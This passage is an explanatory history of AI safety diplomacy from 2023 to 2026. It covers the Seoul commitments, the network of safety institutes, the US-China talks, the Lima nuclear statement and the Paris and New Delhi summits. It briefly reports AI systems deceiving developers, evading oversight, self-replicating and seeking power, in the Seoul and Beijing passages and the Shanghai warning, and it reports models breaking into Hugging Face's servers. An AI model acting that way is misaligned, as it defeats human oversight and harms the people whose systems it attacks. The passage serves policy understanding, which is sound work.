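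The commitments also cover only frontier models, so a company whose best model is a few months behind its rivals' could argue that it has nothing to assess. It would still be committed to publishing a safety framework, but the framework might never apply to any of its products.

No outside body checks compliance with the commitments, and companies had been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the time of the summit, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited an April Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models agreed at Bletchley. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

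Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, called the announcement "a classic case of empty promises" and objected to vague principles such as "secure" and "trustworthy". His criticism would suit many AI declarations better than this one, in which companies promise to produce a specific document by a set date and to include in it a limit they will not exceed.

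Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. This is probably the best argument for them. Once a company publishes a threshold, journalists and researchers can check whether the company keeps to it. They can also object that the threshold is too high, which is difficult if the policy is secret.

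*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that a company's precautions do less good if its competitors do not take similar ones. But the companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so each developer can claim to be about as careful as the others. Yi Zeng, one of the Chinese scientists who had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, raised a similar concern on the day of the announcement. He said that thresholds "need to be interoperable" so that companies and countries would protect one another as well as themselves.

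### Who signed and who stayed out

Nine of the first 16 companies to join the commitments were American, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The others came from five countries, and Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025 (UK Government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), three days before the Paris summit opened. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them.

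| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

This group was wider than the one the White House had assembled, which had no Chinese members. Three Chinese companies have now made the same written promise as OpenAI and Google. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three had published a safety framework by November 2025. Several companies elsewhere had not done so either.

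The largest Chinese developers are missing from the list of signatories. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in Zhipu and MiniMax but did not sign for their own models, and neither did DeepSeek or Moonshot. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the commitments as "adopted by all the frontier AI companies", which is true only if the term excludes these four. Apple, which signed the White House commitments, did not sign these either.

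The organisers had tried to include more Chinese companies and approached several before the summit, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Tencent attended the ministers' meeting. It is unclear why these companies did not sign, but Singer did not think they necessarily lacked interest.

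In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic text announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Singer found that parts of the wording were identical to the Seoul text, and that signatories of both promised red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, and internal structures for managing safety. The Chinese companies went further on data and infrastructure security and made a specific commitment on open-source models.

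The main difference is that the Seoul commitments focus on red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches one, whereas the Chinese text does not. Singer suggests Beijing was anxious to show that it would not overregulate an industry it was counting on for economic growth. But the Chinese pledge had the implicit support of a ministry, and earlier pledges from the same industry alliance had led to regulation. DeepSeek may therefore feel more pressure to keep its domestic promise than Zhipu does to keep its international one.

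The Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate company text from the same summit, is easy to confuse with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Fourteen companies joined it on 22 May, including LG AI Research, Kakao and SK Telecom, which had not signed the safety commitments. The full text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) contains promises on internal risk management, investment, training and support for small businesses, but no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model.

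### The Seoul Declaration and the network of institutes

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The same governments had taken part in the testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and said they wanted countries' rules on AI to be compatible. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text.

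The declaration adds little on frontier risk. The leaders "recognize the particular responsibility" of frontier developers and "note" the companies' commitments, but do not endorse the commitments or promise to monitor them. They do not repeat Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm. They also mention protecting "democratic values", a phrase that the Bletchley governments, which included China, had not used.

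The statement of intent, an annex to the declaration, had a more lasting effect. By May 2024 Japan, Canada and South Korea had followed Britain and the United States in announcing AI safety institutes, and the EU planned to give a similar job to its new AI Office. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) describes the leaders' "shared ambition to develop an international network". Cooperation between the institutes "may include" exchanging tests, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that the leaders set no specific goals or mechanisms.

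The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes it as building on the Seoul statement. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were not founding members.

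Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the test covered general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and the model's tendency to make things up when it should rely on material it has been given. None of this would show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The aim was to learn how to test together, and the experts found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two governments would have to solve that problem before they could apply the same threshold.

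The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, but they did not say how much risk is too much. Governments and foundations committed much of the new money, more than $11 million, to research on synthetic content, such as faked images and AI-generated fraud.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same. They have since met in Seoul and issued a guide to good practice in testing, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network has never included China, though scientists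 from non-member governments could attend its first meeting.

### The ministerial statement and China's absence

On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Most of them had accepted the Bletchley Declaration, though Mexico and New Zealand had not. Brazil, China and Ireland had accepted the declaration but are not listed in the Seoul statement.

The ministers in Seoul were more precise about severe risks than governments had been at Bletchley. Their first example is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Their second is a model that evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This second example explains how people might lose control of an AI system, which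 the Bletchley governments had not done. The ministers gave no example involving cyberattacks, although cybersecurity had been one of the main concerns at Bletchley.

The statement is best known for its promise on thresholds. Ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the levels at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' wording is weaker, since a government could fulfil it by helping to draft a proposal that nobody adopted.

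Shared thresholds would have made the companies' promises much stronger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets the ministers' plan as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the limits companies set for themselves. The companies had left room for this in commitment II, which says their thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If ministers had agreed, for example, on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, the imaginary company in the example could no longer have chosen its ratio freely. But according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), there was still no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds in January 2026.

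China took part in the discussion. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists it among the governments at the ministers' sessions, but not among those that adopted the statement. MLex (2024) also reported that China attended the meetings but was not part of the agreements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* states that China "refrained from signing" the Seoul Declaration, which may be misleading because, according to CSIS, the hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, so it was not at the session where leaders adopted the declaration.

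China's absence from the ministerial statement is more revealing because Chinese officials were present. The British government wrote that it looked forward to "continued engagement with China" but did not explain the absence. Freshfields observed that most of the summit's signatories were Western-allied democracies, but that does not explain much, since India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda all adopted the statement. China may have objected to a particular passage, such as the one on outside evaluations of frontier models, or it may have been unwilling to join work on thresholds that its rivals would lead.

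The gap also affects Chinese companies. Zhipu had promised to align its thresholds with agreements its home government had joined. If the 27 countries had later agreed on a common limit, OpenAI and Mistral would have had to take it into account, but Zhipu could have kept its own.

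## The first US–China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office, but when the presidents met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scientists from the two countries agreed on much more in meetings separate from the government talks.

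### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023, two weeks after their governments accepted the Bletchley Declaration. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they agreed that the two governments should hold talks on dealing with the risks of advanced AI and making it safer.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement to hold government talks on AI, but it gives no purpose for them and does not mention AI risk. It lists AI beside climate change as a new area for cooperation, and reports Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously hurting China's interests. Both governments had publicly promised to talk about AI, but only the American one had said the talks would be about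 safety.

The Americans had pushed for the subject. An account from the American side in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* suggests that Beijing agreed because other countries expected the two strongest powers to lead, and because it saw little downside. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he thought Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely believed some cooperation was necessary but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. The newspaper also reports that the Chinese leaders seemed serious about an emergency line for AI, a kind of incident channel (an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious event involving an AI system). Neither readout mentions an emergency line.

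### Seven hours in Geneva

Before the Geneva meeting, an American official said that the two sides would discuss how they defined "risk" and "safety", and that he expected no joint statement, Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the agenda as the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which allowed either side to bring up almost anything.

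About nine officials from each country talked for seven hours in a hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the limits on chip sales to China.

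Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Both governments called the talks constructive and said that they had exchanged views on AI risks and how to manage them. Each published its own complaint and left out the other's. The American readout, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), says that the United States raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the English version of the Chinese statement in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China protested against American "restrictions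 and repression" in AI. It also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, as Xi's initiative had demanded the previous October. On global governance, the American readout referred only to building "global consensus".

Watson did not explain which misuse she meant, as The Diplomat (2024) noted. A commentary in Geopolitechs guessed that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that she raised them partly for American voters in an election year. If so, she was complaining about the Chinese state's conduct, which Beijing was unlikely to discuss. Terrorist and criminal use of AI would have been easier to discuss, since Xi's initiative had called for joint work against it.

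The same commentary described the meeting as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", though it called a calm conversation a success in itself and predicted another round. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, also admits that Geneva produced no significant results. He says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work, but neither readout lists them.

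### Why there was no second round

In August 2024, Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Beijing and agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described the Geneva meeting as "still the only one so far".

Neither government has given a full public explanation, but several of the Americans involved have. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Beijing saw the chip limits as the most damaging US action on AI, so it had little use for a conversation about risk that left them out. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a "chips for safety" deal was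 rejected in 2024. The United States would have eased its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese commitments on safety.

Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion is understandable, because the United States was ahead in AI and was proposing to discuss limits on it while denying China the best chips. American officials feared, in turn, that Beijing would use talks about safety to bargain for those chips.

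The choice of delegates made this worse. According to Singer, the US sent technical experts while China sent foreign-policy experts. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the same mismatch for the drift into politics and trade. The foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles China's negotiations on global AI governance, according to Geopolitechs. Beijing instead gave the job to the department that manages relations with Washington, signalling that it saw the talks mainly as part of that relationship.

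National-security officials led the American delegation partly for a domestic reason. According to an article in Project Syndicate, most AI regulation in the United States falls to agencies for particular sectors, such as the Food and Drug Administration. National security is an exception, where the federal government has broad authority.

The contrast between experts and diplomats is slightly oversimplified. Yang's delegation included officials from China's science ministry and internet regulator, and Chhabra and Center both held policy jobs. But Yang's department handled the whole dispute with Washington, so it would have been odd for him to ignore the part that concerned AI.

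The two sides also disagreed about the risks. Sullivan thought that Chinese officials found loss of control abstract because they were less interested in artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. He thought they cared more about using existing AI in factories and other industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested or that it was unaware of the dangers. He thinks it took its position because it was behind in AI. The two explanations could be true of different people in the Chinese government.

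Many Chinese experts doubted that Washington was serious. Geopolitechs reports that American experts kept asking whether China would control catastrophic risks as strictly as the United States. Some Chinese experts replied that Chinese companies already had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while American companies had mostly made voluntary commitments. Congress had not passed such laws, but the two groups were partly talking about different things, since rules on watermarks do little to prevent a biological attack.

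### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China cooperated more easily at the UN. The General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI on 21 March 2024 and a Chinese-led one on 1 July, both without a vote. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, along with more than a hundred other governments. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only non-military AI.

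The American resolution is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It encourages governments to promote safeguards throughout a system's life and to have risks identified and reduced before people use it. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law.

The Chinese resolution is mainly about helping developing countries build up their own AI, through training, shared knowledge and better infrastructure. It repeats the American phrase about safe, secure and trustworthy systems but adds little on how to make them so. It does not mention chip controls, but Chinese diplomats could cite its call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment against them.

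Neither country had to give up much to support the other's resolution. The resolutions do not single out frontier AI, set risk thresholds or provide for inspections. The United States could endorse help for developing countries without easing any chip restrictions, and China could endorse safeguards without showing anyone its models. But these were the only texts on AI that both governments formally supported in the year between Bletchley and Lima, and both presidents later cited them as common ground.

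### The nuclear sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that Biden and Xi affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

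The first Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), contains the nuclear sentence and mentions the UN resolutions, but omits the passages on AI risk and military AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a longer account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes them. It is unclear why the first version was shorter. In the second, Beijing acknowledged in its own words that the two presidents wanted to "deal with risks of AI systems", which it had not done after the Woodside meeting.

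Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement about nuclear weapons before. He said he knew of no imminent plan to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*).

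A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text on the same subject in Seoul. That text came from a summit on military AI in September 2024, not the AI Seoul Summit in May. Sullivan would not say why Beijing had changed its mind. In his 2026 essay, he recalls that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China risked a visible disagreement with Moscow by accepting it from Washington.

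The same essay says that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun by about the time of Woodside, months before the Geneva talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the agreement, but on Sullivan's timing, the dialogue can at most have contributed to it.

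The presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes their statement more broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, a term that also covers the systems that detect attacks and pass on orders. A military could let AI software identify incoming missiles, choose targets and recommend a launch, and still comply with the statement if an officer had a few minutes to approve the recommendation. The presidents did not define "human control" or arrange any way to check it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

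MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement was not a formal agreement, because each government already wanted to keep humans in charge, whatever the other did, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so together. That seems right, and it explains why the statement was possible, since neither side had to give up any chips or weapons. The statement still had some value, because each government can now quote the other's published words if it sees signs of a change in policy. It came two years before the military pledge of November 2026.

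Chip controls came up in Lima too. Xi criticized the American policy of "small yard, high fences", which means strict controls on a small set of technologies, and Biden defended it. When reporters asked whether Trump would carry out what the presidents had agreed on AI, Sullivan said he had received no assurances. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but they had not seemed very interested. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

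### What the scientists agreed

Several track-two dialogues, in which scientists or former officials from different countries talk without speaking for their governments, ran before, during and after the official talks. R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in one on AI and national security, told Brookings in 2026 that anxiety about what AI could do to national security seemed to unite the two countries.

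The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior computer scientists and governance experts. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award. In a statement published the day before the Bletchley summit opened, the participants called on governments to require the registration of models above a certain capability, and on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

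The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five red lines. Geoffrey Hinton was among the Western signatories, and the Chinese ones included Yao, Zhang and Yi Zeng. They stated that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
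- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

This is far more specific than anything the governments had agreed on, though words such as "unduly" and "serious" are open to interpretation. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, whether they had crossed the fourth line depended on how much damage counts as serious.

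Two months before Chinese diplomats in Geneva reportedly dismissed loss of control as academic, some of China's most respected computer scientists had signed the Beijing statement, which warned about AI systems that seek power and deceive their makers. The disagreement in Geneva was therefore not simply between American and Chinese views of the technology, as the usual account suggests.

At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below these thresholds, but would have to make a convincing case that any model above them was safe. States would also agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies, and an international body would link their safety authorities.

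The Venice group also wanted funding for research on verification, or ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI. This was probably their most important proposal for the official talks, since neither government would accept serious limits if it had to rely on the other's word. It is also the most difficult to carry out. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do.

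The dialogue's participants met in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned that some AI systems had already shown signs of deceiving their developers and evading control. They called on developers to provide safety assurances before deployment, and on governments to set red lines that other countries could verify.

There are signs that governments listened, but no clear proof. In May 2024 the ministers in Seoul named two dangers that resemble the Beijing red lines: help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that copy themselves without permission. But other experts had also been warning about both, and China did not adopt the ministers' statement. The Lima sentence covered a danger that was not on the Beijing list. Singer sees more change among Chinese researchers. He reports that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,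 found the lab's results similar to his company's.

Other unofficial groups sent recommendations directly to the two governments. Participants in a dialogue on the digital economy did so in October 2025, in a consensus agreement published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American non-profit.

By May 2026, several Chinese policy experts were proposing measures similar to those from Venice. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, partly because one country might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai suggested that the two countries exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone. AI Safety in China, which collected these views, cautions that they are not official policy, though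 they help shape the debate in Beijing.

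## The summits after Seoul: Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations, 2025 to July 2026

After Seoul, the summit texts covered severe risks less and less. The Paris statement of February 2025 was mainly about sustainability and access to AI, and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 does not contain the word "risk". The number of countries signing grew from 28 at Bletchley to 60 in Paris and 89 in New Delhi. Neither summit produced the shared risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul. By the summer of 2026, severe risk was back on the agenda at the United Nations and the G7, while China was founding its own AI organisation.

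### The Paris statement

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. "Action" meant getting people to use AI, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about the technology. He also announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

The summit's statement is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that it pledges an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The signatories want to reduce digital divides by making AI more accessible, and to ensure that its development is transparent, safe, secure and trustworthy. They also prioritise "making AI sustainable for people and the planet", and the statement notes that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time.

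The Paris statement uses "safe" as one adjective among several. The governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not repeat the earlier warnings about catastrophic harm, biological weapons or models that evade human oversight. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, saw a leaked version during the summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he writes that it made "only the most cursory allusion" to the aims of Bletchley.

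The programme had the same priorities. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, says the organisers scheduled no follow-up. Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risks as science fiction. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published less than two weeks earlier, was presented at a side event in a back room.

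China signed the Paris statement, although it had not adopted the ministers' statement in Seoul. The Paris text had none of the passages on outside evaluations and thresholds that may have deterred China in Seoul, and its aim of narrowing digital divides was close to Xi's 2023 initiative.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The two governments refused "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The American government declined to explain its refusal, so the best guide to its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He wanted international rules that would help companies develop AI, and he wanted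 the United States to be other countries' preferred supplier.

Many observers speculated that the administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that Washington had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, American negotiators helped keep severe risk out of a statement that their government then refused to sign.

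Britain complained that the text was too weak. The government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address "harder questions around national security". A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

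Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought Britain was risking its credibility as a leader in safe AI, but the trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal because it would help British firms work with American partners. Campos and Touzet read the refusal as a possible sign that Britain wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley. That reading was reasonable in February 2025 but became harder to hold a year later, when Britain endorsed a text in New Delhi that contains even less about national security.

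### What became of the shared thresholds

The ministers in Seoul planned to propose thresholds before the Paris summit and had begun to work out how to judge whether a model's risks were severe. In the text reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, they suggested looking at a model's capabilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand attack, where people will use it and how many it will reach.

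*AI risk thresholds*, a paper for the Paris summit by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, pointed out that countries already define acceptable risk internationally for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It asked governments to agree in Paris that AI needed standard thresholds too, and afterwards to commit to developing them and putting them into practice.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan for writing any. Transformer concluded that the summit had ignored the Seoul promises entirely. Strictly speaking, no government had broken its word, because the ministers had promised so little. They had not put anyone in charge of the drafting or said what would happen if the Paris summit ended without a proposal. By then the United States had a new administration that did not want to discuss safety, and the French hosts had a different agenda. The plan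 seems to have lapsed without anyone formally deciding to drop it.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published two months after the 2025 Paris summit, argues that because governments had not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, companies and organisations focused on AI safety were deciding for everyone else. It describes existential risk as speculative and argues that talk of it distorts these decisions. Yet, like many people who fear extinction from AI, it concludes that the public should have a say in the limits that companies now set for themselves.

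### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series to take place in the Global South, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, which came out late on Saturday, a day after most people expected it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026). The 91 endorsers are 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

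The United States, China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed the declaration. Nigeria, Türkiye, Pakistan and South Africa are not on the list of endorsers in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, although Nigeria and Türkiye had adopted the Seoul ministerial statement.

The text has seven "Chakras", or pillars, which include access to AI resources, scientific research, workers' skills and energy efficiency. The pillar closest to the subject of Bletchley is "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the governments say "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but do not specify those aspects. They also recognise the importance of voluntary industry-led measures. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration.

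The verbs are as weak as any in these texts. The governments mostly "recognize" or "take note" of things, and they use the word "voluntary" ten times. They say they "remain committed" to "advancing our shared aspirations", but they set no threshold or deadline and appoint nobody to check what countries do. The most practical safety item is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt.

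| Summit text | Countries | US, UK, China | Severe risks named | Risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | All three | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", from misuse or loss of control | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | US and UK | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight | Proposals planned before Paris |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 60 | China only | None | None |
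| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 | All three | None | None |

The Trump administration could sign the New Delhi declaration without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech there and urged other countries to achieve "AI sovereignty" by building on American technology. Nothing in the declaration conflicts with either position, and it includes a promise to respect national sovereignty.

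Companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills, and to test their models more thoroughly in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. The Asia Group's *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, but no Chinese company.

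The seven foreign companies on that list had all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The New Delhi commitments leave in place the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models but add nothing to it. They address poor performance in some languages, which matters to users and can also weaken safeguards, but no result would oblige a company to stop. Nolan mentions no deadline or auditor, though outsiders can at least see whether a company has published its statistics.

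Stuart Russell, who helped convene the scientists' dialogues on AI safety, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was more critical, saying that people in the corridors were discussing child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

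### The institutes and their network

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. The institute was to focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes.

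Governments kept testing frontier models under the new names. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that the American center signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the center's standing in Washington is uncertain. In June, President Trump created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to frontier models and put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only consulted.

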